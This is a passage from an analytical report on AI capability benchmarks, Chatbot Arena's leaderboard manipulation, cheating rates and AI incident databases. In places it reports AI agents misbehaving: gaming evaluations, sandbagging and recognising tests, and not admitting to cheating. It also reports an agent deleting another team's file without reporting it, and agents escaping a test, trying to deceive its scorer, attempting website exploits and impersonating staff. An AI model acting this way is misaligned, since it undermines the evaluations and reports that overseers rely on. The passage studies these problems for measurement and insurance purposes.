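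Forecasters came to trust credit spreads after researchers tested them against later recessions. An equivalent test of an AI capability index would record failures for a year at many companies using models with different scores, then check whether the scores predicted the failures. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science* says that developers of AI benchmarks often lack formal notions of validity, reliability and calibration. Epoch and METR handle the statistics better than that, but no one seems to have tested either index against recorded failures in this way.

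### Money and early access

According to Epoch AI, Google DeepMind funded the paper behind the ECI's method, and members of DeepMind's safety team helped write it. The index includes Google's Gemini models. Epoch owns the index outright and publishes its code, so outsiders can check the calculation. But under the IOSCO Principles, the administrator of a financial benchmark would have to manage and disclose a tie like the one with DeepMind.

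METR relies on donations. Artificial Analysis has private investors, including the AI researcher Andrew Ng, whose newsletter disclosed the stake while reporting on the index.

All three depend on developers for early access to models as well as for money. Artificial Analysis tested Claude Fable 5 before its launch. Epoch and METR both tested Claude Mythos Preview before release, according to *Epoch AI*, an online summary of Anthropic's documents. Early access lets an administrator publish a score on the day a model comes out, but a developer that disliked its last score could refuse access next time. No rule requires developers to share unreleased models with these organisations.

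METR publishes a model's figure only once the model is public, and it warns against treating its list as a complete record of the most capable models. Developers can keep their strongest models private for months, so a regulator who watched only the published indices would have an outdated view of AI capabilities. For example, Anthropic never released Claude Mythos 5 to the public, so Artificial Analysis and others could not test it when Fable 5 came out.

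Anthropic also has its own version of the ECI, which it used in safety evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview. It copied Epoch's code and added its own tests, which now make up most of the input data. These data overlap little with Epoch's public tests, so the two sets of scores are not comparable. Both are called ECI, whereas LIBOR's users knew there was one published rate.

There are also few independent critics. One statistician wrote a series of posts about the ECI, studied for METR how its modelling assumptions affect the time horizon, and then took a job at Epoch (AB Statistical Consulting, *Joining Epoch AI and linkpost*). The move is probably good for the ECI, but it leaves one fewer outsider to check it.

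## Chatbot Arena and the manipulation of AI scores

Chatbot Arena ranks AI models by the answers people prefer, so it needs no list of test questions. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started the site in 2023, and it is now a company called Arena. A visitor types a request, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. Because visitors bring new requests every day, developers can't simply train a model on the answers, but they have found other ways to raise their scores.

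### From votes to a score

Counting wins would be unfair, because some models face stronger opponents than others. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a score R and assumes that:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A computer finds the scores that best fit all the votes. A model that wins 64 per cent of its votes against an opponent with 1,000 points gets about 1,100. A model that wins only half its votes, but against an opponent with 1,200 points, gets 1,200. The curve that relates the gap in scores to the share of votes won has the same shape as the one in Epoch AI's capability index, with an opponent in place of a test. A lead of 20 points means winning about 53 per cent of votes.

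The method assumes that the votes behind each score are a fair sample, which isn't true if a developer can test a model many times and publish only the best result.

### The best of 27

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined two million votes on 243 models and found that some developers tested many versions of a model on Arena under anonymous labels before choosing one to release. Meta had 27 such versions on the main ranking in March 2025, just before it released its Llama 4 models, and 16 more on the ranking for images. Google had ten between January and March, and university labs had none. Most of the authors worked at Cohere, which has its own models on Arena. They disclose this and say they began the study after Cohere's models seemed to get too few votes.

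Testing many versions inflates the best score even if all of them are equally good. If each score has a standard error of 10 points, roughly what 1,200 votes give when opponents are evenly matched, some versions will score higher by luck, and the developer will pick the luckiest.

| Equally good versions tested | Average error in the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 points |
| 10 | 15 points |
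| 27 | 20 points |
| 50 | 22 points |

Singh and colleagues could not see the private scores, so they entered two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. They also entered two different versions of a larger Cohere model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, and nine other models ranked between those.

Arena's *Our Response* disputes much of this. It correctly points out that the margins of error of the two identical copies overlap, but a developer that picks the best of many scores benefits from that error. Arena's objection to the estimated size of the effect is stronger. The paper says in one place that ten versions add about 100 points, and in another that 20 versions add about 50. Both figures are simulated, and Arena objects that the simulation's spread of scores is arbitrary. For luck alone to add 100 points with ten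 versions, the standard error would have to be about 65 points.

Arena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The simple calculation above gives about 14 for that case, which roughly agrees. Arena adds that the gain disappears as new votes arrive. That is right, but it takes time, and the launch-day headlines will already have been published. If a lucky version starts with 1,200 votes and an error of 20 points, another 2,000 votes still leave an error of about 7.5 points when Arena pools them all.

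Arena also argues that private testing benefits everyone by helping developers find their best model. This argument would be strong if the public always got the model that won on Arena. In April 2025 Meta's Llama 4 Maverick rose to second place, puzzling users who thought it was worse than models ranked below it. According to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, the likely reason was that Meta had entered a slightly different version, "optimized for conversationality".

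### Who gets the votes

Developers also learn from the requests that visitors type. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4 per cent of Arena's data and Google 19.2 per cent, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, shared 29.7 per cent. On some days a single model from OpenAI or Google took part in 34 per cent of votes, while the highest daily share for a model from the startup Reka was 3.3 per cent. Arena had also quietly stopped showing voters 205 of its 243 models, but officially listed only 47 as retired.

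Arena replied that open models made up 40.9 per cent of the total, and that the paper's figure of 8.8 per cent left out models such as Llama. Most of this disagreement is over what counts as "open". The paper's current version lists 8.9 per cent for fully open-source models and 29.7 per cent for open-weight models, or 38.6 per cent together. Arena said it shows the best models more often because visitors enjoy them more. That makes sense for a website, but it gives the most training material to the companies already in front.

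### Arena's rules and customers in 2026

Arena has since changed some of its rules. Under its policy *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, in force since April 2026, a developer that gets a score for a model before launch must confirm in writing that it will release the same model. The score is preliminary until Arena collects enough new votes after the release. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models, has logged every change to its method since July 2025, and publishes its ranking code and part of the data.

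Arena did not adopt the most important change Singh and colleagues proposed, which was to publish the score of every version, with no option to retract. They also suggested a limit of about three private versions at a time, but developers may still test as many as Arena has room for. Developers receive the results privately and can withdraw an unreleased model, though nobody can stop the test of a model that is already public.

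Arena's customers are now largely the companies it ranks. In September 2025 it started selling detailed evaluations to AI developers and other businesses. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the service's annualized revenue reached $100 million by June 2026, up from $30 million in January. In October investors valued the company at $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). Credit rating agencies have a similar conflict with the issuers who pay them. No public evidence shows that paying customers get better scores, but Arena would find it harder to strictly limit private tests for clients than for companies that don't pay it.

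Arena has also begun to measure risk. With the October funding it launched an Alignment Index, which covers whether models do things nobody asked for, attribute facts to the wrong source or claim to have finished work they haven't done. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元*, 2026), several OpenAI models were near the top of the first ranking and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 came sixth.

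### Other ways a score can mislead

The oldest problem is contamination, in which the questions in a test, or close copies of them, end up in a model's training data and the model can score well from memory. This often happens by accident, because people copy public tests across the internet. Training on similar questions has a similar but milder effect. Singh and colleagues trained copies of a model on different mixtures of data, and its win rate on ArenaHard, a set of 500 questions from Arena, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent as the share of Arena data went from zero to 70 per cent. The gains on other tasks were limited, so the model had mostly learned what Arena's users ask and like. Arena objects that an AI judge marks ArenaHard, so the result may not hold for human voters.

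A model can also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars cut their emissions when they detected a laboratory test. A model that behaved more safely during a test would get too good a safety score, and one that deliberately underperformed would get too low a capability score. *CS2881r Week 8 When Agents Prefer Hacking to Failure* reports experiments with four models on a coding task, in which Claude Opus 4 sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was in an evaluation. Models don't always write down what they have noticed, so the absence of such remarks is only weak evidence that a model hasn't recognised a test. Arena argues that any fixed test stops working once a model recognises it. This argument favours Arena's own product, but it is probably true of many tests.

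Agents, meaning models that carry out long tasks with software tools, can exploit the scoring. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) examines how 22 models passed a set of cybersecurity tasks. The average pass rate was 41.5 per cent, but 37.1 per cent of the passes involved cheating, such as looking up a published solution. Without those, the rate was 26.1 per cent. An index built on the higher figure would overstate what the models can do by more than half. It would also rank them unfairly because, as the US standards agency NIST (2025) notes, loopholes in effect penalise models that follow the intent of the instructions.

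The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found attempts to cheat in every model it checked. GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1 per cent of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that, when asked, the models did not reliably admit to cheating and said it was wrong less than half the time. More capable models did not cheat more or less often, which AISI takes as a sign that cheating depends heavily on how a developer trains its models.

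### Gray Swan's cheating rates

Cheating spoils a capability score, but how often an agent cheats is also useful to know for anyone who plans to give it real work. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan began publishing this rate for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, as the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one example, in which an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

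| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom of this table is far too large to be chance. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent, so neighbouring models are harder to separate. An insurer would be unwise to read 0.8 per cent as the chance that an agent cheats on a given job at a client's office. The figure depends on which 25 scenarios Gray Swan wrote, and some models may have had low rates because they recognised that they were being tested.

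### Doing Business

People can try to influence a ranking even when no contract pays out on it. The World Bank's annual *Doing Business* report used 41 indicators to rank 190 countries by how easy it was to run a company there. Governments cared a great deal about their rankings.

In 2017 a draft of the World Bank's *Doing Business 2018* ranked China 85th, down from 78th. Senior Chinese officials had been complaining about the ranking for months, and the Bank was negotiating with its member countries for more capital. *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021), the report of the law firm the Bank hired, describes what followed. Aides to the Bank's president asked for a simulation that added Hong Kong's data to China's, which would have lifted China to 70th. The Bank's chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, ruled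 that out for political reasons and asked for another solution. Staff then looked for figures they could plausibly argue about and changed three, which raised China's score by nearly one point and returned it to 78th.

The lawyers did not accuse the Chinese officials of doing anything improper. Georgieva disagreed "fundamentally" with the findings about her role, according to *World Bank Staff Boosted China and Saudi Arabia Rankings*.

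Two years later, staff raised Saudi Arabia's score so that it would overtake Jordan on a list of the most improved countries. Saudi Arabia was also a paying client of the Bank's advisory service. After the country's poor result the year before, Bank employees had tried to include the ranking in its advisory contracts.

*Data Integrity in the Production Process of the Doing Business Report* (World Bank, 2020) reports that nine of the 15 staff interviewed by the Bank's internal auditors had felt pressure to manipulate data, and eight said they had done it. Fear of retaliation kept them quiet until June 2020. Each figure went through a three-stage review, but over three editions staff made 112 changes after that review without documented approval from senior managers. In December 2020 the Bank corrected the data for four countries and still planned another edition (World Bank, 2020), but it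 ended *Doing Business* in September 2021 (World Bank, 2021).

Banks submitted false figures to LIBOR, whereas the World Bank's own staff altered the *Doing Business* data. The staff had no financial stake in the result, but their employer depended on the governments it ranked, as Arena now depends on AI developers. Arena's scores would be harder to alter unnoticed, because they are calculated by a published method from a great many strangers' votes. An alignment or safety index that relies on staff to judge whether a model misbehaved would be easier to alter unnoticed, as *Doing Business* was.

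### Defences and their costs

Keeping the questions secret, as Gray Swan does, is the simplest defence against contamination, but it prevents outsiders from looking for faulty or slanted questions. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) discusses the risks of relying on evaluators that hide part of their process, and counts Arena among those evaluators. Secret questions can also leak. When an evaluator sends them to a model on the developer's own servers, the developer can record them, unless the two have agreed otherwise.

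Leaked questions soon lose their value when a benchmark keeps switching to fresh tasks. Arena gets fresh tasks free from its visitors, but it needs at least 1,000 votes to score each model, and visitors' preferences don't always match what a business needs. Writing new professional tasks costs far more, and different batches of tasks need some overlap before anyone can compare their scores.

Registering every submission deals with selective reporting, which is also why medical journals require researchers to register drug trials in advance. Publishing only the number of versions tested would help too, since a reader who knew that Meta had tried 27 could subtract about two standard errors from the winner's score. Developers would probably test fewer early versions if every poor result became public. Some might also leave for a rival site with looser rules, so a single ranking can't easily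 impose registration.

Independent running means the evaluator tests each release itself and publishes the result, whatever it is. Gray Swan says it does this and pays for the public tests, although it also sells private evaluations to AI developers, according to Faisal. Agents can still cheat on independent tests, so someone has to check what they did. AISI's staff read its test records by hand before publishing a capability result, which slows them down. The worst cases take much more work. In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and looked for ways to deceive its automatic scorer. Outside investigators then had six days to get through more than 70,000 messages and files, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). Evaluators rarely have long before the next model is released. Gray Swan's tracker lists three new Google models and two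 from OpenAI between 10 and 18 November 2026.

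## AI incident counts

AI incident counts start from events outside the laboratory, such as a robotaxi driving into floodwater or a scammer cloning a daughter's voice. They should therefore be closer to what insurers have to pay for than Gray Swan's cheating rates, which come from scenarios its staff wrote. Hurricane loss indices use claims that insurers report to a compiler. AI has no such compiler, so the people who count its incidents rely mostly on news reports.

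### Two collections and a relabelled copy

A small American non-profit, the Responsible AI Collaborative, runs the AI Incident Database (AIID). It covers alleged harms and near harms to people, property or the environment that involve an AI system. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, and human editors decide whether it describes a new incident. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 123 named contributors had sent 4,932 of the 5,866 submissions by spring 2026. The database therefore largely reflects what a small group of people happened to read. It held 1,460 incidents that spring, and by mid-November its numbering had reached 1,828.

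The OECD uses software to select and label AI incidents and hazards. *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the process, which the OECD introduced in November 2024. A news service groups articles about the same event and passes on the events that mention AI, about 1,000 a day. One language model discards those that seem irrelevant, and a larger one labels the rest. An *incident* has caused harm, such as an injury, a violation of rights or damage to property, while a *hazard* could plausibly cause such harm. The larger model then labels each article separately, and the event takes the most common label. For example, an event first labelled an incident becomes a hazard if two of its three articles are labelled hazards.

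In early December 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards. Mengesha and colleagues counted 14,530 in the spring, 5,312 of them hazards, so the list grew by more than 20 entries a day between the two counts. The threshold for a hazard is low. On 2 December the monitor added separate entries for Elon Musk's warning that AI could end humanity, the Greek prime minister's warning to students about deepfakes, and a Swiss regulator's warning about cyberattacks.

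MIT's tracker uses a language model to rate each incident record in the AIID for ten kinds of harm, such as physical, financial and privacy harm, with separate ratings for direct, indirect and inferred effects. It adds no incidents of its own. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) uses 44,940 of these ratings, covering 1,498 incidents at 30 ratings each.

| | AIID | OECD monitor | MIT tracker |
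|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Alleged harms and near harms | Harms (incidents) and plausible future harms (hazards) | Whatever the AIID includes |
| Who decides | Human editors | Language models | AIID editors, then a language model for the ratings |
| Sources | Submissions, mostly news articles | An automated news feed | The AIID |
| Total | About 1,800 in November 2026 | About 19,565 in December 2026, including hazards | 1,498 in the data behind a September 2026 paper |

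Severity ratings would be useful to an insurer, since a plain count gives a death the same weight as a false citation. But MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports that when two experts independently rated ten incidents, their agreement on severity was only 0.31, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Several models agreed with the experts' joint answers at least that well, which is a low standard. The models did much worse at judging an incident's risk level under EU law, so the team rewrote the instructions for that rating and tested them on the same ten incidents. MIT plans a larger study with new incidents.

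Insurers also want to know how a system failed. According to *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), none of the three collections requires its records to include how an AI agent went wrong.

### One event, several counts

In late October 2026 the safety-testing firm Trajectory Labs was evaluating publicly available models when its AI agents attempted exploits on the website of Epoch AI, the research group behind the capability index, and impersonated staff. Epoch described three events, which the AIID recorded as one incident, number 1,828. Under the OECD's definitions the events look like a hazard, unless someone can show that they caused actual harm.

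The legal definitions are narrower, as a comparison in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) shows. A "serious incident" under the EU's AI Act involves a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Epoch events probably involved none of these. California's law includes models that deceive their developers, but only outside tests designed to provoke the deception, and only if the deception materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. The agents' target was Epoch, not their developer, so the events probably don't count under that law either.

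Repeated coverage can also turn one event into several. The OECD's software adds new articles to an event for four days, and any article that appears later is likely to become a separate event. On 2 December 2026, the monitor listed a new incident about Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books, which was more than a year old, because a Croatian novelist was among the authors affected.

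Mengesha and colleagues measured the effect on one narrow topic. They counted conversations in which an AI chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm in American users, or failed to discourage them.

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching AIID records | 2 | 12 |
| Cases of harm described in those records | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 |
| Matching OECD entries | 8 | 77 |
| Individual cases left after cleaning the OECD entries | 1 | 3 |
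| Estimated number of such conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million |

The huge range in the second row comes almost entirely from two AIID records about general patterns, one of which concerns an OpenAI statement on how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking. The OECD's 77 entries fall to three because most are duplicates, reports of lawsuits or articles about chatbots in general. Depending on the row, the problem grew tenfold, sixfold, threefold or by two thirds in a year, and a newspaper could report any of these figures as the rise in "AI incidents".

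### Correcting for news coverage

The AIID added 108 incidents from November 2025 to January 2026 and 148 from May to July 2026, a rise of 37 per cent, according to Atherton, its lead editor. But at least 15 of the later incidents concern Kosovo, where reports of manipulated election videos had led Atherton to search back through the local press. Without those 15, the rise would be 23 per cent. Atherton (2026) warns in *AI Incident Roundup* against treating such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. The Kosovo search was worthwhile because those events would otherwise have gone unnoticed abroad, but counts gathered this way do not form a consistent time series.

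A harm enters a database only if somebody notices it, recognises AI's part in it, records it and tells someone, and if the database then picks up the report and accepts it as within scope. If half the harms that reach each of these six stages pass it, one harm in 64 is counted. If public interest in AI then raises the pass rate at one stage from a half to three quarters, the count rises by 50 per cent even though the amount of harm hasn't changed. Some kinds of harm are also more likely to be counted than others. A chatbot that shocks an American user is far more likely to make the news than a credit model that quietly penalises some postcodes in a country where few people speak English.

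Economists faced a similar problem when they tried to measure uncertainty from newspapers. In *Measuring Economic Policy Uncertainty* (2016), Scott Baker, Nicholas Bloom and Steven Davis count the articles in ten large US newspapers that contain at least one word about the economy, one about uncertainty and one about policy, such as "Congress", "deficit" or "Federal Reserve". They divide each paper's count by the total number of articles it published that month, so if a paper's output doubles from 8,000 articles to 16,000 and its matching articles rise from 40 to 80, the share stays at 0.5 per cent and the index doesn't change. They then put the ten papers on a common scale, average them and set the mean for 1985 to 2009 at 100.

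Baker and colleagues also tested whether the word search worked. Trained readers used a written guide to judge whether each of about 12,000 articles discussed uncertainty about economic policy. An index built from their judgements had a quarterly correlation of 0.86 with the computer's index. The computer's index had a correlation of 0.58 with the VIX. This rose to 0.73 when the researchers replaced the policy words with words about the stock market, as one would hope if the method picks up the kind of uncertainty it searches for.

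The OECD's monitor shows incidents and hazards as a percentage of all AI events in the news. That share has fallen even though incidents seem to be getting more attention. Part of the fall could come from an increase in product launches, which add to the total number of AI events. For example, if incidents rise from 300 to 450 while AI news doubles from 10,000 events to 20,000, the share falls from 3 per cent to 2.25. Dividing the same incidents by all news, as Baker and colleagues do, would show a rise.

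Neither denominator corrects for changes in what editors consider newsworthy. An editor who would have ignored a wrongful arrest involving facial recognition in 2016 may put it on the front page in 2026. This matters less for an index of uncertainty than for incident counts, because anxious news coverage arguably adds to investors' uncertainty, whereas a chatbot's harm to a teenager is the same whether or not a journalist hears of it.

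### A check against crash reports

Counts of deepfake and chatbot incidents have no benchmark equivalent to the VIX, but counts of self-driving incidents have a better one in California's mandatory reports. The state requires companies that test self-driving cars on its roads to report every collision within ten days and their autonomous mileage every year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the collision reports with the AIID's self-driving incidents from January 2019 to February 2025. The AIID recorded at most four incidents a month, while the state received up to 22 collision reports a month. The correlation between the two counts was 0.12, and allowing for delays of up to six months in either direction raised it only to 0.20.

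Abraham and colleagues borrow their main idea from epidemiology. During an outbreak, health agencies know that case counts are unreliable, so they assign the disease to a phase and choose their response accordingly. The paper defines six phases for a type of AI incident:

1. No evidence that it occurs
2. Rare
3. Expanding rapidly, without effective controls
4. Endemic, without effective controls
5. Endemic, but under control
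6. Rare and under control

They then assigned a phase to every month twice, once from the AIID's incidents and once from the state's collision reports. The two versions agreed in 15.3 per cent of months, compared with 9.7 per cent expected by chance. The phase assigned most often from the AIID's incidents was the first, although the state received at least one collision report every month.

Differences in scope probably explain some of the mismatch. The AIID's incidents apparently include Teslas under human supervision, which don't belong in a record of autonomous testing. But self-driving cars should be an easy case for a database that relies on news, since their crashes are public, physical and often covered by journalists. If the count is unreliable for them, it is hard to trust it for fraud or bad medical advice.

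The mileage reports add a measure of exposure, meaning the amount of activity that could have gone wrong. From December 2020 to November 2024, the AIID's count of self-driving incidents was roughly flat while the cars drove much further, so incidents per million miles fell. Chance could explain the fall (p = 0.27).

Abraham and colleagues propose that a panel of experts declare the phase, using incident data along with everything else they know. To illustrate, they worked from the AIID alone and picked out three turning points in California, including the company Cruise's withdrawal after an accident in October 2023. The demonstration is not very convincing, because anyone who follows the industry already knew about Cruise. Still, the approach is sensible for a regulator choosing between watching and acting, but it would be unsuitable for a contract because the parties couldn't check the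 panel's judgement against a rule.

Demand for such declarations already exists. Four days after an AIID blog post described deepfake fraud as a default business model, a Guardian headline attributed a similar claim to a "study".

### Harm per use

Mengesha and colleagues also separate harm from exposure, but they look only at whether each is rising or falling. The analyst first specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which event counts as harm and over what period, then estimates harm and exposure in two successive periods. A problem is "escalating" if both exposure and harm per use are rising, and "mitigating" if exposure is rising but harm per use is falling. It is "concentrating" if exposure is falling but harm per use is rising, and "receding" if both are falling. If the evidence is too poor, the analyst leaves the problem unclassified. A constant bias does not affect the comparison,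 so a database that always misses 90 per cent of cases still shows the right trend.

For chatbots and self-harm, the exposure is the number of conversations in which American users sought support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. OpenAI reported that about 0.15 per cent of its weekly users showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues applied that share to all chatbots, which gave about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. Using OpenAI's figures for how often its models responded badly, they estimated that 2.4 million conversations were harmful in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

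2024: 2.4 ÷ 4 = 60%
2025: 4 ÷ 12 = 33%

The total rose by two thirds while the rate almost halved, so they classify the problem as "mitigating". Allowing for errors of up to a factor of two in the harm estimates and 1.5 in the exposure estimates, they put the probability of that label at 58.6 per cent and of "escalating" at 9.8 per cent. The rest is unclassifiable.

This method sets out the problem clearly, but the incident databases contribute almost nothing to its answer. The harm estimate is the exposure estimate multiplied by OpenAI's rate of bad responses, so the falling rate only reflects OpenAI's own grading of its newer models. The calculation also assumes that other companies' chatbots, including the companion apps popular with teenagers, improved at a similar pace. Mengesha and colleagues tried to classify cyberattacks and deepfake scams but couldn't, because attackers don't report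 failed attempts, so nobody knows the total number of attempts.

### The incident-to-usage ratio

The most ambitious attempt at a single incident rate comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that sells insurance for AI agents and has its own standard for them, AIUC-1. In July 2026 it published *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on the insurance market. In it, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) wanted an equivalent of road deaths per mile driven, so they collected four series on incidents and five on usage for 2023 to 2025.

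| Incident series | Usage series |
|---|---|
| AIID incidents involving generative AI | Monthly users of Google's Gemini |
| OpenAI's user notices, moderation actions and reports of child abuse material | Weekly users of ChatGPT |
| Anthropic's account bans and reports of child abuse material | Daily messages to ChatGPT |
| Lawsuits over generative AI (173 in three years) | Text processed by AI models, across providers |
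| | Business spending on access to models (counted twice) |

The method is to set each series to 1 in 2023 and average the series in each column. By 2025 the incident index stood at 3.77 and the usage index at 19.26:

3.77 ÷ 19.26 = 19.6%

By this measure, incidents per unit of use fell by about four fifths in two years. Business spending alone grew 25-fold, while incidents recorded in the AIID about doubled.

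Trout and colleagues tested the result by leaving out one series at a time. The ratio ranged from 11.2 per cent without ChatGPT's weekly users to 30.9 per cent without the AIID. They also removed every possible pair, which makes 45 variants in all, and the ratio fell in 44 of them. Because the variants share most of their data, this is much weaker evidence than 44 separate studies would be.

The exception is the variant without the AIID and the lawsuits, which leaves only the disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic. The incident index then reaches 145.8, and the ratio rises to more than seven times its 2023 level. Trout and colleagues attribute this to missing data, and they are probably right. OpenAI published no 2023 figures for notices or moderation actions. Anthropic published none for banned accounts and reported no child abuse material that year, and growth from zero cannot be expressed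 as a multiple. The companies' own records therefore cannot confirm the fall, which depends on news reports and lawsuits for its starting point.

The missing data seem to affect the other figures too, because they don't fit a plain average. Four series averaging 3.77 add up to 15.08, but the three that remain without the AIID average 5.94 and add up to 17.82. The AIID's value would have to be −2.74, which is impossible for a count. The usage index has the same problem when ChatGPT's weekly users are left out. The most likely explanation is the treatment of series that begin in 2024. The appendix mentions estimating their earlier values or excluding them, but gives no rule that would let a reader reproduce the numbers.

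The series deliberately leaves out one large event. In 2024 OpenAI abandoned a feature that let people make shared chats discoverable, and it removed the existing links in bulk. These removals made up more than 80 per cent of the moderation actions OpenAI took on its own initiative that year, so including them would have multiplied the 2024 figure by more than five. Leaving them out was reasonable, since withdrawing a feature isn't an incident. It probably also worked against AIUC's conclusion, because including them would have made the growth to 2025 look smaller. Still, the case shows how much one product decision can change such a series.

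The incident index also mixes lawsuits, which allege that harm happened, with account bans, which may have prevented it. A company that hires more moderators will ban more accounts even if its users behave no worse. The only comparison within one company avoids some of these problems. From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI's moderation figures grew 5.1-fold and ChatGPT's daily messages grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio of moderation figures to messages fell by only about an eighth. This comparison covers a single year, but it differs sharply from the headline result.

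The ratio leaves out the cost of each incident, which matters to an insurer. If incidents per use fell to 19.6 per cent of their old level while the average cost rose 5.1-fold, the expected loss per use would stay the same. The rest of the report gives reasons to worry about rising costs, since it describes the worst cases as growing from false refund policies in 2022 to wrongful death suits in 2025.

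AIUC has a commercial interest in showing that AI is becoming more reliable, because it sells AI insurance. Contributors to the report included staff of the insurers QBE and Generali and the broker Aon, as well as researchers affiliated with OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies whose disclosures supply two of the four incident series. Contributing didn't imply agreement with every claim. AIUC has also lobbied the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, for common indicators of exposure and a shared way of classifying incidents and near misses. Its *Response to Consultation* used AIUC-1 controls in the worked example.

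The appendix itself calls the incident index "a very noisy signal" and claims only that usage is growing faster than incidents, which is probably true. But there are few outsiders to check it, since Sean McGregor, who developed the AIID, co-authored the AIUC report and both epidemiological papers.

### Reporting laws

Mandatory reports could eventually replace news articles as the source of incident counts, as they have for self-driving cars in California. So far, the reporting laws cover few companies and mostly extreme events.

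| Rule | Who reports | Deadline | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, otherwise 15 | August 2026 in the original act |
| EU code for general-purpose AI | Developers of the most capable models that sign it | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Legal duty since August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | January 2026 |
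| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | 72 hours | January 2027 |

Article 73 has the widest reach on paper, because "high-risk" includes systems for hiring, credit scoring and medical devices. But it has little effect on a system until the EU's other high-risk rules apply to that system. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing those rules to as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

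The general-purpose code covers models rather than the products that contain them. It focuses on four dangers, which *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) lists as weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. Its signatories send their reports to the EU's AI Office and have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model.

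SB 53 covers "critical safety incidents", which include harm from a catastrophic risk, the kind of deception described above, and injuries or deaths after someone steals a frontier model or its developer loses control of it. New York's legislators first planned a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, but the final version of the RAISE Act adopts California's definition, which will make reports from the two states easier to combine.

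Very little of this will be public. Mengesha and colleagues note that EU reports go to different authorities, none of which has to combine or publish them. California exempts individual reports from its public records law, but its emergency services office must publish an anonymised summary every year from 2027. Because the law covers only a handful of developers and defines incidents narrowly, the summary may contain only a few incidents, which will be difficult to anonymise. An insurer could learn from it that a catastrophe nearly happened, but not how often a customer service agent promises a refund that the company doesn't owe, because no law in the table requires anyone to report that.

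### Near misses and confidential reports

Sidhu and colleagues point out that AI has no widely used system for collecting near misses, unlike established high-risk industries. Aviation's system began after a TWA jet hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, in December 1974, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly avoided crashing. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

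Since 1976 NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator. Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics report their own mistakes and close calls. NASA can't fine anyone, and it removes identifying details before it shares a report. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, even if the FAA learns of it another way. This protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. The system now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year.

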